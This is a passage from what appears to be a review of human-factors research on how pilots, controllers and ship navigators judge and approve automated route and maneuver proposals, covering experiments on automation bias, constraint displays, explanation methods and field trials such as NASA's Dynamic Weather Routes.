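In Case 3, four of the ten pilots who saw the computer's route at the start chose it, compared with one of the ten who only sketched. With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. Case 1 gives firmer evidence that the computer's proposals changed what pilots did, but the computer's route in that case was acceptable, though less cautious than the routes chosen by most pilots who only sketched.

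Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's poor route at the start went on to plot routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups, so those who took the poor route had not simply trusted the computer. One pilot compared the computer's route with his original one, studied the weather and sketched a western alternative. He rejected the alternative because the forecast showed moderate turbulence over its last third, and went back to the computer's route, though he said in the debriefing that he preferred the western one. He had held the western route to a standard that he didn't apply to the computer's, and chose the computer's by default after ruling out his own.

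The experiment shows that an experienced pilot can study a bad route on a map, compare it with a better one and still choose the bad one. This is a subtler form of automation bias than approving a plan unread, and a better drawing of the path might not prevent it. Every pilot saw the routes drawn over the weather, so the results can't show what effect the drawing had.

Sketching seems to have helped because it made pilots look closely at each leg. To choose the next waypoint in Case 1, they had to zoom in on the point where the route turned toward the destination. There they could see how close one leg came to the storm, and several began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on the national map, where it seemed fine. Layton and colleagues admit that they also overlooked the forecast's uncertainty when designing the case.

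But sketching also had drawbacks. In Case 2, the four sketchers who went south used about 3% more fuel and arrived about eight minutes later than they would have by going north. Three pilots in the sketching group had not looked at the map of the winds. In Case 3, one sketcher went around the east side of the storm and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another independently chose the same poor route as the computer, picking one waypoint at a time and never comparing the whole route with an alternative.

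### Errors that pilots never noticed

Pilots can also approve a bad plan because they don't notice anything wrong with it. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied automation that needs the pilot's approval to act, like level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction included goals that the aircraft could not meet together, and in others, the flight computer carried out a reasonable instruction incorrectly.

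The pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop what the automation proposed. They did particularly badly when the computer carried out the instruction incorrectly. Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, adds that they were most likely to miss such an error when the automation did more than they expected.

One possible reason is that pilots stop looking once they find the action they expected. The same could happen on a ship. If an operator expects a 30-degree turn and the system proposes that turn combined with a drop to 6 knots, a plain line would show the turn but not the change of speed. Ghosts would be closer together at the slower speed, but she would notice only if she looked at their spacing.

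*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) describes its display comparison as one between graphics and text. The study combined the two formats with time pressure, which is close to the test that the maze experiments left out. Its findings on time pressure and type of conflict do not establish that graphics protected pilots from approving a bad proposal. But they are still discouraging about approval as a safeguard, because pilots met a conflict in every descent and should have had more reason to be suspicious than on an ordinary flight.

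### Reasons, confidence and context

Other experiments kept the plan the same and changed the information shown with it. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used RoboLeader, the software agent that recommends route changes for a convoy, and varied how much of the agent's reasoning people saw. The map always showed the convoy's current route as a solid line and the proposed alternative as a dashed one. Some recommendations were wrong, and the researchers counted both the wrong ones that people accepted and the right ones that they rejected.

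In the first of two experiments, icons on the map marked possible dangers on the current route but not on the proposed one. People who saw RoboLeader's reasons were less likely to accept its recommendations uncritically. When the researchers added further information that made the reasons ambiguous, people became more complacent again and their performance fell. In the second experiment, the icons marked dangers on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect, and differences between participants mattered more.

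The dashed line in the first experiment showed where the convoy would go, but not what it would meet there. People couldn't check the plan by looking at it, so they had to rely on the reasons given for it. Once the map showed the dangers along the proposed route, people could check the plan themselves. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer. It also suggests that a predicted path drawn over an incomplete picture of the traffic on a ship's display is a poor basis for approval, even if the line itself is easy to read.

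People in the second experiment also rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations at every level of reasoning, and they rated it lower for trust and usability. The additional rejections are an improvement only if most of them were of bad plans. Different people took part in the two experiments, so this comparison is also weaker than one within a single experiment.

Showing the system's confidence has helped less. In *When Transparency Fails*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022) gave people a simple simulated ship collision-avoidance task, with advice that was usually but not always right. Some of the advice came with a confidence rating that reflected the situation's actual difficulty. People who followed the advice passed other ships at a greater distance, so it was generally worth following. But the rating didn't make people follow the advice more often or make their maneuvers safer.

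How often people follow advice is not a good test of a confidence rating by itself. A useful rating should make people follow the advice more when confidence is high and less when it is low, and the two effects could cancel out. The unchanged safety is more informative, because the distance at the closest point of approach also reflects what people did after rejecting the advice. The experiment did not test drawn paths, so its evidence about ghosts and lines is indirect, but it does make a faint or blurred ghost look less promising as a way to warn operators that a plan is doubtful.

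An experiment on landing a spacecraft shows that a test without errors can easily mislead. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked people recruited online to act as the commander of a craft orbiting Mars. In each of ten scenarios, participants decided whether a probe should follow a computer-generated landing trajectory. They saw the trajectory as six charts, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. One chart plotted latitude against longitude, and the others showed quantities such as speed, heating and acceleration. The charts therefore described a predicted path but did not show it on a map.

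Some people started with the charts. Others first saw screens on the landing conditions, which were dust storms, the angle of entry into the atmosphere and the positions of navigation satellites. Everyone made a decision, saw whether the computer's decision matched theirs, and then made a final decision. There was no time limit.

In the first phase, with 90 people, the computer's verdict was always right. Participants who hadn't seen the conditions disagreed with it more at first, but many changed their minds, and every group ended up agreeing with it about 90% of the time. Based on those final decisions, the screens about conditions had no clear benefit, and deferring to the computer seemed sensible.

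In the second phase, with another 90 people, the computer's verdict was wrong in four of the ten scenarios. People who hadn't seen the conditions now agreed with the wrong verdicts more often than people who had (p = 0.0006), but even the best-informed people agreed with them around 40% of the time. A wrong verdict could be to approve a bad trajectory or to abandon a good one. The published results combine the two, so readers can't calculate d′ from them.

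The experiment's design probably made the screens look more useful than they would be in practice. The computer failed only in certain weather, and one of the screens showed the weather, so people had the information they needed to work out when not to trust the computer. Designers of a real system rarely know in advance which factor its planner will mishandle, and if they did, they would try to fix the planner.

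### How a constraint display works

A constraint display shows the operator where a proposed maneuver lies among all the safe and unsafe ones. One example is the solution space diagram, which researchers at Delft University of Technology have developed for air traffic control. Each point on it stands for a velocity. The point's direction from the center gives the heading and its distance gives the speed, so an arrow from the center can represent a proposed maneuver.

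Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021), in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control*, show how software builds the diagram for two aircraft. The same steps work for the ships in the worked crossing, with a safe distance of one mile:

1. The software treats the other ship as standing still and looks at how one's own ship moves relative to it. The other ship is 5.66 miles away to the northeast. Any relative motion within about 10 degrees of northeast passes less than a mile from it, so the dangerous motions form a wedge with its tip at the center of the diagram.
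2. The software adds the other ship's real velocity, 12 knots to the west, to every point in the wedge. This slides the wedge across until its tip is at the point for 12 knots west. The wedge now covers the actual headings and speeds that one's own ship should avoid, and engineers call it a velocity obstacle.
3. The software cuts the diagram off at the lowest and highest speeds that one's own ship can manage.
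4. With more vessels nearby, it draws a wedge for each. The area that no wedge covers contains the safe headings and speeds.

At 12 knots, the wedge in the worked crossing covers all headings within about 20 degrees of north. If the ship keeps its heading, the wedge covers speeds from 8.3 to 17.3 knots. The operator can see that a 15-degree turn is not enough, that the proposed 30-degree turn clears the wedge by about 10 degrees, and that slowing to 6 knots would also work. But the diagram also shows a 30-degree turn to port as safe, because its geometry does not include the COLREGs.

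The diagram covers only the next step. Nunes and colleagues note that it doesn't show when to turn back toward the planned route, that the original version left out the time until two aircraft come too close, and that it can't show changes of height. *Solution space concept* (Klomp, Riegman and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach to whole routes for aircraft that must reach a certain point at a set time. A detour makes the route longer, so the aircraft has to fly faster to arrive on time, and its top speed limits how far it can stray. The possible turning points fill an ellipse, with the aircraft at one focus and the point it must reach at the other. If that point is 100 miles ahead and the aircraft can fly 10% faster than planned, it can go at most about 23 miles to one side at the halfway mark. The software colors a turning point red if it would bring the aircraft too close to another,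 and amber if the two would stay only just far enough apart.

Constraint displays depend on the same kind of data as predicted paths. If the other ship in the worked crossing is actually moving at 6 knots, the tip of its wedge should be at 6 knots west. The wedge would then cover headings from about 11 to 39 degrees to starboard, including the proposed turn, and leave the present course clear. A diagram based on the wrong speed shows the turn as clear and the present course as blocked, so the operator would have good reason to approve a maneuver that creates the danger.

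But the diagram gives her one way to notice the error. The tip of each wedge marks the other vessel's velocity, which she can compare with that vessel's motion on the radar. This works only if the radar and the diagram get their data from different sources.

### Diagnosing faulty air traffic advice

Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested whether people could use such a mismatch to find faulty advice. In their simulation, the main screen showed aircraft positions from radar, while the wedges used data broadcast by the aircraft themselves. In some runs, one aircraft broadcast a position 7.5 nautical miles behind its radar position, an error of a size found in field studies. The error moved the aircraft's wedge and could open a gap in the diagram that looked safe but led to another aircraft.

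A person can find the fault because a wedge opens toward the aircraft that causes it and is wider when that aircraft is near. If the wedge doesn't line up with any aircraft on the radar, something is wrong. The mismatch is easy to see with two or three aircraft but harder to see with many, because the wedges overlap, and it almost disappears for an aircraft more than about 50 miles away.

The participants were 16 students and staff at Delft who knew the diagram well but were not professional controllers. All could open the diagram for any aircraft. Half also had the diagram linked to the radar picture, so clicking on a wedge highlighted its aircraft and pointing at an aircraft highlighted its wedge. Each person did four measured runs, with and without the fault, in simple and in complex traffic. Every run contained four pieces of advice, three of which were wrong in the runs with the fault.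 People had 30 seconds to accept or reject each one, after which the system carried it out unless they had rejected it.

In complex traffic, people with the links were better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining what was wrong with its data (p = 0.046), but they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice. Both groups accepted much of it, and only three of the 16 people rejected all or nearly all of it.

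This happened partly because the simulation let people steer an aircraft by hand only after the system had given advice about it, whether or not they accepted the advice. Ten of the 16 participants tried to control as many aircraft as they could, so they clicked the buttons to dismiss the advice and then steered the aircraft as they preferred. The accept button was above the reject button, which may have made it easier to click. Their acceptances therefore don't show that they thought the advice was right.

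Others noticed an error but misjudged what it was. They thought the faulty aircraft was off to one side of its reported track rather than ahead of its reported position. To them, the advice seemed inefficient but not dangerous, so they accepted it and made a small correction. They had to make more corrections later because they had not dealt with the real error.

The links also made people do more work. In simple traffic with the fault, people who had them opened more diagrams and took longer to respond. Borst and colleagues suggest that the links showed people more ways to solve each problem, which made them less satisfied with the proposed solution. A display that shows every safe maneuver gives the operator more reasons to disagree with both sound and bad proposals.

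All 16 participants had a constraint display, so the experiment can show the effect of adding links to the diagram, but not whether the diagram helps people catch more bad advice than a predicted path would.

### Testing the remedies

People accepted bad plans for different reasons in these experiments. Olson and Sarter's pilots often didn't notice the conflict, one of Layton's pilots judged his own route more strictly than the computer's, and many of Borst's participants wanted to take over the controls. A remedy for one of these problems may not help with the others.

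Asking operators to judge the situation before they see the proposal is meant to stop the machine's answer from shaping theirs. Layton's sketchers, who never saw a proposal, provide some support for this approach, but they used more fuel and time, and their result in the case with the poor route is too uncertain to settle the matter. Rieger and Manzey's luggage experiment also supports it, since advice protected people from the effect of a shorter time limit only when it came after their own inspection. Everyone in Srivastava and colleagues' experiment judged first, so it can't show whether that order is better, but many participants still agreed with a wrong verdict, which means judging first is not enough by itself.

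An operator with one minute can't plan a complete maneuver and then check the machine's. She might have time to look at the traffic for ten seconds and choose "starboard", "port" or "slow down" before the predicted path appears. If the path then turned the other way, she would know at once that either she or the planner had missed something. None of these experiments tested this method, and it wouldn't help her catch a turn in the expected direction that passes too close to another vessel.

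Making people mark each risk factor had weaker results. In the Mars experiment, half the participants had to label each of the six charts "good", "bad" or "maybe" before deciding. The labeling had no significant effect on how often they agreed with the computer when it was wrong (p = 0.12), and they tended to report more mental demand and frustration than the other participants. Someone who labels all six charts correctly may still not know how to weigh one "bad" against five "goods".

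A different kind of participation worked better in *Fault management in supervisory control*, in which 30 maritime students diagnosed faults using a support tool. One version of the tool asked them to enter the symptoms before it recommended an action, and the other recommended the action directly. The advice was the same, but students took more wrong actions with the direct version. Perhaps entering the symptoms made students look at the system itself, whereas labeling the Mars charts only made participants there look again at information they already had. The equivalent on a ship would be asking the operator to point out the vessel that the maneuver must avoid, which might also reveal that the planner was avoiding a different one.

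The evidence for showing constraints is mostly about awareness. Van Dam (2014), in *Ecological Approach to Pilot Traffic Awareness*, compared two displays for pilots who had to keep clear of other aircraft. One showed safe combinations of heading and speed, and the other showed separate bands for heading and speed, with markers for a recommended maneuver. Pilots understood the traffic better with the combined display but did not perform better. Van Dam suggests that such a display could help pilots judge automated proposals, but warns that using it well takes a good deal of training.

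A constraint display would also be more useful against faulty data if it used a different source of information than the planner. Borst's participants could find the error only because the radar and the broadcasts disagreed. However, Klomp and colleagues describe an earlier European tool for controllers in which the program that detected conflicts and the one that drew the zones to avoid sometimes gave different answers, and controllers came to distrust it. An operator who sees two sources disagree needs some way to find out which is right, such as checking the other ship's speed on the radar herself.

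Finally, people may be tempted to go right up to a limit they can see. Van Dam found that pilots who could see the boundary of the safe zone sometimes flew closer to it. An operator checking a ship's proposal might likewise approve a turn because its arrow lies just outside the wedge, even though a small error in the other ship's speed would put it inside. The amber margin in Klomp's design is one way to reduce this risk, if the designers make it wide enough to cover the actual errors in the data.

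## Small simulator studies and interviews with navigators

Counting the bad plans people accept shows how often they make mistakes, but often not why. To learn why, researchers can show a few navigators proposed maneuvers in a simulator and ask afterwards what they understood. Three ship studies of this kind, with 7, 19 and 4 participants, were too small to show how well a display works, but they found problems that the larger experiments weren't designed to detect.

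### A minute to judge a dotted line

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, came closest to reproducing the situation of an operator called to a ship she hasn't been watching. They told seven final-year deck-officer students, all with at least two years at sea, that they were in charge of eight ships run by an AI. When a red flag went up, the student went to that ship's bridge, a full simulator with radar and two electronic charts. The student then had at least 60 seconds before the ship had to maneuver to avoid a collision.

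One chart showed the proposed maneuver as a dotted red line, without reasons or alternatives. The autopilot would follow the line unless the student intervened. Each student worked through eight situations taken from real traffic in a Norwegian fjord. An experienced navigator had chosen all the maneuvers beforehand, so no AI was involved. In four situations the proposal was suboptimal, meaning it would not have caused a collision but better solutions existed.

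Afterwards, the students answered questions by making a mark on a line, and the researchers converted each mark to a percentage.

| Question | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How accurate the system was | 60% | 20% | 88% |
| How reliable it was | 61% | 19% | 98% |
| How easy its reasoning was to understand | 59% | 21% | 78% |
| How well they understood the way it assessed the traffic | 40% | 11% | 69% |
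| How comfortable they would be relying on it for critical decisions | 44% | 16% | 75% |
| How important it was to understand its reasoning | 87% | 65% | 100% |
| Overall experience | 74% | 59% | 88% |

An average of 59% for understanding means that the average mark was a little past the middle of the line, not that the students understood 59% of the maneuvers. With only seven marks, the average is imprecise, and its standard 95% interval runs from about 41% to 78%.

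In the interviews, the students said they could often tell the reason for a maneuver from the traffic and the COLREGs. Five of them said this was much harder when the system had to account for more than one other ship, and nearly all mentioned the same situation.

### The path that seemed to pass ahead

In that situation, two ships were approaching from starboard. The proposed path passed astern of the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but the students thought it turned to port and passed ahead of both. The mistake is easy to make with a plain line, which can run ahead of the other ship's symbol on the chart even though that ship will have crossed before one's own ship arrives.

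The misreading also complicates scoring. This proposal was one of the suboptimal ones, so a student who rejected it because they thought it passed ahead of both ships would have made the right decision for a false reason. A researcher who counted only rejections would record this as a success for the display.

Madsen and colleagues do not report how many proposals the students followed or overrode, so we can't tell from the study whether the students distinguished the better proposals from the worse. The nearest evidence is their answers when asked whether any suggestions had been misleading. Two students said no, although half the proposals were suboptimal. Among the others, two thought the system should have started its maneuver sooner and two mentioned the situation with two ships. The published answers add up to eight for seven students, so even these small counts should be read with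 some caution.

A study this small is better at finding a problem than at measuring how common it is. If one navigator in five would misread a given kind of line, a study of seven people has a 79% chance of including at least one who would, and a study of four has a 59% chance. Finding no misreadings among four people would therefore be weak evidence that the display is clear.

### What the students asked for

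All seven students wanted to fast-forward the maneuver to see how it turned out. One proposal was an animation in two windows, one showing the maneuver and the other showing what would happen if the ship did nothing. If only two-thirds of navigators wanted this, all seven in a sample would ask for it about 6% of the time, so the wish is probably widespread, at least among students like these.

All seven also wanted to know how the system built its picture of the traffic. Four asked for the COLREGs rule it was applying and its reasons for the maneuver, three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several maneuvers in order of preference.

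Not all of these requests would have prevented the misreading. The label "crossing, give way" fits a path that passes ahead as well as one that passes astern, and marking both ships would not have shown when each reached the crossing point. Playback would have shown this, and so would ghosts, which take less time to use. Navigators already know the trial maneuver on their radar, and people tend to ask for improved versions of things they know, so their requests are good evidence that a display is missing something but weaker evidence about what to add.

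All the students thought such a system would be helpful, though they didn't necessarily agree with its suggestions. One called it "really helpful as a starting point". It is reasonable to want that from an adviser, but an operator with a minute left may not have time to improve on a starting point.

### Suggestions that navigators can play ahead

*Navigators' views of a collision avoidance decision support system for maritime navigation* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes how navigators in Sweden had already tested a system with several of these features. The system, Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring (AIM), was made by the marine equipment company Wärtsilä. It gave advice to a navigator on the bridge, who could ignore it and steer the ship as usual.

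AIM draws its suggested route on a chart, with one dash for each minute, and links the navigator's ship to the vessel the maneuver is mainly meant to avoid. Tiles beside the chart offer alternatives, such as slowing down. The "play ahead" function moves the ships forward along their predicted paths, assuming that every other ship keeps its present course and speed.

The 19 participants were Swedish men, including seven fourth-year students and two pilots. They worked in groups of three, each man on his own simulated bridge, and went through three traffic situations of about 25 minutes. They had AIM in some runs and only the usual equipment in others. Each group then discussed the experience for about an hour. Fifteen participants had said beforehand that they felt positive or very positive about automated decision support, and none had felt negative. Participants may also have influenced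 one another in the group discussions, so a view that all 19 expressed carries less weight than it would if it came from 19 separate interviews.

The navigators used AIM mainly to check their own thinking. They called it a "buddy", a "co-pilot" and a "thought checker", and they liked it most when its suggestions matched their plans. If its suggestions differed from their plans early in a run, they quickly dismissed it, and some considered it potentially dangerous. They were more tolerant of later mismatches when the early suggestions had matched.

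That last reaction could be a serious problem for validation. A planner might handle the simple opening of an encounter well but make a mistake when a second ship turns. By then, the operator would trust the planner somewhat more because its earlier proposal matched their own judgment, though the later proposal needs just as much checking. An experiment could test this by showing the same bad proposal to some operators after several sound ones and to others at the start.

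The navigators thought play ahead would improve safety more than any other feature. They compared it to the trial maneuver and valued seeing the consequences of a turn and when to return to the original route. One navigator wanted the computer to do the mathematics while he used his seamanship to decide.

The COLREGs require navigators to observe "good seamanship", and everyone interviewed knew what it was but defined it differently. Their definitions commonly included considering how one's own maneuver would affect other ships in the area. AIM didn't do this because it evaluated each encounter from its own ship's point of view. The navigators all agreed that AIM had no seamanship and that no algorithm could have any. They had seen this limit in AIM during use, but their claim about all algorithms is a prediction about technology, on which navigators have no special authority. Planners that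 simulate several ships together already address part of their complaint.

Some navigators also worried that colleagues would take shortcuts, stop thinking for themselves and gradually lose their skills. One said people find it easier to trust what they see on a screen than reality. Most thought that knowing the COLREGs would matter even more with such a system, because someone has to notice when it is wrong. They generally worried about inexperienced or poorly trained users rather than themselves. People often talk about risks this way, so it is hard to judge from an interview how much they would rely on the system themselves.

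Several navigators also saw AIM as a "black box" and wanted to know how and why it had arrived at a suggestion. They wanted more information even though they knew it could overload them. They also praised AIM for being simple and having no unnecessary functions, but designers can't fully provide both simplicity and more information on one screen.

### What the same navigators did

Interviews can't show how much AIM's advice changed what the navigators did. In *Operationalizing COLREGs in SMART ship navigation*, Weber, Aylward and colleagues (2022) compared the same navigators' written plans with AIM's suggestions and with their ships' tracks.

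| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Navigator and AIM picked the same ship as the main one to avoid | 44 of 56 (79%) |
| Navigator's plan was the same as or similar to AIM's main suggestion | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| Navigator kept wholly or largely to his plan | 51 of 58 (88%) |
| Navigator correctly or nearly correctly predicted another ship's maneuver | 67 of 109 (61%) |
| AIM probably changed what the navigator did | 11 of 29 (38%) |

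AIM usually confirmed what the navigators meant to do, which helps explain why they liked it. This agreement also means most of AIM's suggestions were easy to judge, as they were for the drone pilots in the maneuver study.

The last row is the most relevant to reliance. Weber and colleagues judged that AIM had probably influenced a navigator if he followed its suggestion instead of what he had written down. Some of these changes must have been small, because only seven of the 58 navigators' tracks departed completely from the plan. Others might have happened without AIM, since navigators often adjust to what other ships do. Still, people who described AIM as a way to check their own decisions seem to have followed it in more than a third of these cases. The researchers did not classify the changes as improvements or mistakes, so the figure measures AIM's influence but not the navigators'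 judgment.

AIM's drawings also caused some misunderstandings. One of the alternatives was a full turn, meant as a last resort but not labeled as one, and some navigators thought AIM rated it as highly as the other options. In other runs, AIM showed a maneuver to a ship that was supposed to hold its course while the others kept clear. The maneuver was at least 15 minutes away and necessary only if the other ships did nothing, but some navigators were puzzled that AIM suggested anything at all. An operator who rejected such a path would be objecting to a maneuver that the system wasn't proposing to make yet. Labels such as "emergency only" or "only if the other ship does not turn" would help, because the line looks the same whether or not the maneuver is conditional.

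Playing a suggestion ahead can miss a conflict when the other ship also turns, as one traffic situation shows. A ship called Alpha was overtaking another, Charlie, with land to starboard, while Bravo approached head-on from 12 miles away. AIM's main suggestion was a turn to port for Alpha and a turn to starboard for Bravo. Since Alpha and Bravo were facing each other, both turns led to the same side. Playback on either bridge would keep the other ship on its old course and show a clear pass, but the two turns together could create a new crossing situation.

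This makes the navigators' own predictions important. They predicted another ship's maneuver correctly or nearly correctly in 61% of cases, with only three ships in the area. When they were wrong, they usually adapted, and no unsafe situation resulted. But a remote operator who approves a path because the playback showed no conflict may not be watching if another ship departs from its predicted path.

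### Explaining a path by comparing it with another

The navigators who called AIM a black box wanted reasons. Jose and colleagues generate them by comparing the proposed path with paths that the planner rejected. Their method has five steps:

1. The planner proposes its cheapest candidate maneuver.
2. The software picks two paths for comparison. One is the original route. The other is the cheapest candidate with a feature that a navigator might expect, such as a lower speed or a turn to port. In the study, the researchers chose this feature by hand for each situation.
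3. For each comparison, the software subtracts the costs one by one and keeps those on which the proposed path does better.
4. It selects the cost with the largest difference in the proposal's favor.
5. It replaces that cost with something a navigator can understand, such as the CPA, the number of a COLREGs rule or a change of speed, and puts it into a ready-made sentence.

The example below uses the worked crossing. Its costs are made up, and the one cost left out is zero for all three paths.

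| | Proposed: turn 30° to starboard | Original route | Alternative: slow to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Departure from planned speed | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Departure from planned course | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Change from previous speed | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Change from previous course | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total cost** | **7** | **110** | **16** |
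| CPA | 1.46 miles | 0 miles | 1.79 miles |

The turn's penalties are lower than the original route's by 90 for collision risk and 20 for rule violations. The software picks collision risk and might write, "Turning passes the other vessel at 1.46 miles, while the original route passes at 0 miles." The turn's penalties are also lower than those for slowing down, by 12 for departing from the planned speed and 4 for changing speed. The software might then write, "Turning keeps the planned speed, while slowing reduces it by 6 knots."

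The second sentence is true but omits that slowing would give the other ship more room. The method includes only costs that are lower for the proposed path, and this planner treats collision risk as zero beyond the safe distance of one mile. An operator could easily assume that the turn was also the safer choice. Showing the CPA beside each of the three paths would correct that impression.

The explanation also depends on how the designers weighted each factor. If they cut the weight on collision risk to a fifth, its saving would fall from 90 to 18, less than the 20 for the rules. The first sentence of the explanation would then cite a COLREGs rule instead of the distance, although the ships and their paths were the same. Either explanation accurately describes the planner's arithmetic, which helps show how the planner weights each factor. It can't reveal that the planner is using the wrong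 speed for the other ship, because the comparison uses the same data.

### Four officers and four proposals

Jose and colleagues showed the display to four mariners who held, or had held, senior deck officers' certificates. In each of four trials, they watched a video of a small, fast boat approaching other traffic, while the map showed the proposed path, the original route and one alternative. They could pause and rewind the video before accepting or declining the proposal, though the researchers reminded them that the situation was urgent.

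All four officers accepted the proposals in the first two trials, which had one other vessel each. In the third, two vessels were approaching head-on, and three of the four officers declined. They wanted to talk to the other vessels and take a different maneuver that would break one of the COLREGs. The fourth officer accepted, and said seeing the alternative had helped with the decision. In the last trial, the boat had to give way to one vessel and hold its course for another. One officer declined, but the published results don't include the reasons.

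In the third trial, the officers rejected a path in favor of an agreement they thought they could reach with the other crews. Their refusals don't show that they had spotted a bad plan, because the researchers had not classified the proposals as sound or flawed, and the other vessels in the video could not answer the radio or change course. Officers can learn from an explanation that such an agreement breaks a rule, but not whether the other crews would accept it.

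Talking by radio isn't clearly safer, though the wish to talk is understandable. Weber and colleagues note that maritime guidance warns against using radio to avoid close encounters, and that investigators still find cases where ships were doing this before they collided. The navigators in their study had radios but almost never used them to resolve a situation.

The officers did not always need the explanations. One said he hadn't paid much attention to them in the first trial, which involved one other ship and a familiar turn, because he could understand the maneuver from the trajectory. Another thought explanations could help with several ships and even shorten reaction times. However, the officers' ratings suggested explanations added to their workload, and Jose and colleagues propose showing them on request.

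The officers gave the explanations good ratings for helping them understand the system's reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or decline a maneuver, perhaps partly because the screen lacked a camera view and some of the radar and chart tools they normally use. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may explain some of the enthusiasm. Every officer saw the explanations in every trial, so it is impossible to tell whether the explanations changed anyone's decisions.

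Three of the four wanted to choose the alternative themselves. That seems sensible, because the most useful comparison is with the maneuver the operator had in mind. But one officer said lower-speed alternatives were unnecessary, since ships rarely slow down to avoid each other. In the worked crossing, slowing down leaves the most room, and an operator who never asks to see that option would not find this out.

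### Ships that answer questions

If navigators want to talk to other vessels before accepting a maneuver, an autonomous ship could handle some of that communication. In *Conversational user interfaces for maritime autonomous surface ships*, Hodne, Skåden and colleagues used a ship simulator to test a prototype that let other ships and shore stations ask an autonomous ship about its status, decisions and intentions in ordinary language. Such an interface would spare the remote operator some radio calls.

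The prototype gave coherent answers, but people found it less trustworthy than a human officer. It was not connected to the system controlling the ship, so some of its answers were wrong. Its voice also lacked human intonation, and it seemed unable to collaborate.

The missing connection is the most serious of these faults for an operator checking a proposed maneuver. She could approve a path that passes astern of another vessel while her ship sends that vessel's crew a message describing a different maneuver. Even with a working connection, any agreement between the ships could change the plan, and she would have to check the new path. The display would need to show her ship's commitments to each vessel.

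*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) describes a conversational interface for people supervising autonomous vehicles. It could answer an unusual question that a fixed template doesn't cover, such as why the ship isn't waiting for a ferry to pass. But typing or speaking the question takes up part of the minute the operator has, and a fluent wrong answer could mislead her more than a blank screen would.

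### Where preference and performance part

Some of the navigators' comments match the results of larger experiments. The students found proposals harder to understand with more than one other ship, and complex traffic also reduced situation awareness in van de Merwe and colleagues' experiment. Navigators in that experiment took longer when they saw the system's reasoning, which fits the extra workload that officers reported in Jose and colleagues' study. The students' wish for playback resembles the preference for displays that support projection in Madsen and colleagues' 2025 experiments.

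The comments are less reliable as evidence of how well people judge. One of the seven students rated the system's reliability at 98% after a session in which half its proposals were suboptimal. As a group, the students rated the experience at 74% but their comfort relying on the system for critical decisions at only 44%. That low comfort would be healthy if they also checked the proposals carefully, but the rating doesn't prove that they did.

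Shared routes are the clearest example of a feature that navigators want but that may not make them safer. Several of the navigators who tried AIM suggested adding other ships' planned routes, and some saw this as the next step toward more automation. In an earlier route-sharing experiment by the same research group, however, navigators who liked the routes broke the COLREGs more often with them than without them. Navigators also like playback, but none of these studies compared how many bad maneuvers they caught with and without it.

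## Field trials and systems in service

Field trials can show whether people manage to use a display during ordinary work and what happens after they accept a proposal. They are much worse at showing whether people accept the right proposals, because the proposals come from real traffic and weather, and usually nobody knows how many of them are bad. In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which proposals are bad.

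### Rerouting flights around storms

Airlines plan flights around forecast storms with a wide margin, but a storm may have moved by the time an aircraft reaches the area. Dynamic Weather Routes (DWR), a NASA tool, searches for aircraft in flight that could now take a shorter route. NASA and American Airlines began testing it in July 2012 on the airline's flights over and around Fort Worth, Texas. *Operational Evaluation of Dynamic Weather Routes at American Airlines* (McNally, Sheth and colleagues, 2013) describes the first three months of the trial.

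When DWR found a route that could save about five minutes or more, it added the flight to a list and sounded an alert. One of the airline's coordinators, who deal with air traffic control, could then open the proposed route on a map. The screen also showed the time saved, the distance from storms, conflicts with other aircraft and how crowded the airspace ahead would be. The coordinator could move the waypoints, change where the aircraft rejoined its original route, or accept, reject or cancel the proposed route. Cancelling a route meant that it might become acceptable later.

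After accepting a route, the coordinator printed the picture and carried it across the room to the dispatcher responsible for the flight. A dispatcher who agreed could send the route to the pilots, who could then request it from an air traffic controller. Four sets of people could therefore stop a bad route, whereas only one can stop a bad maneuver on the remotely supervised ship.

DWR proposed routes for 637 flights in those three months. Staff had time to open 156 of them and accepted 71, some after changing them. They canceled another 67 without giving a verdict, which seems to leave only 18 outright rejections. The acceptance rate depends heavily on which of these numbers goes underneath:

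| Period | What is counted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| August–October 2012 | Every flight with a proposal | 71 of 637 (11%) |
| August–October 2012 | Proposals that staff opened | 71 of 156 (about 45%) |
| August–October 2012 | Proposals accepted or rejected outright | 71 of 89 (80%) |
| 2013 | Acceptances compared with rejections | 7 of every 8 (88%) |
| Later in the trial | Proposals that dispatchers reviewed | 65% |

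The 2013 figure comes from Borchers (2014), and the last one comes from *Improving Operational Acceptability of Dynamic Weather Routes* by Evans, Sridhar and McNally. A reader could quote the 88% figure to praise the tool or the 11% figure to criticize it.

Staff mainly rejected routes that cut through the streams of aircraft descending into Dallas, clashed with standard reroutes already in force, passed too close to storms or entered crowded airspace. DWR's designers had deliberately left in the routes through arrival streams because those streams are sometimes quiet. In rejecting routes, staff supplied knowledge that the software lacked, which is the purpose of having a person review them.

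McNally and colleagues also changed the software to discard routes through narrow gaps between storms, such as those less than 25 nautical miles wide. The poor route in Layton and colleagues' experiment ran through such a gap. Removing these routes before anyone sees them is probably safer than relying on people to reject them.

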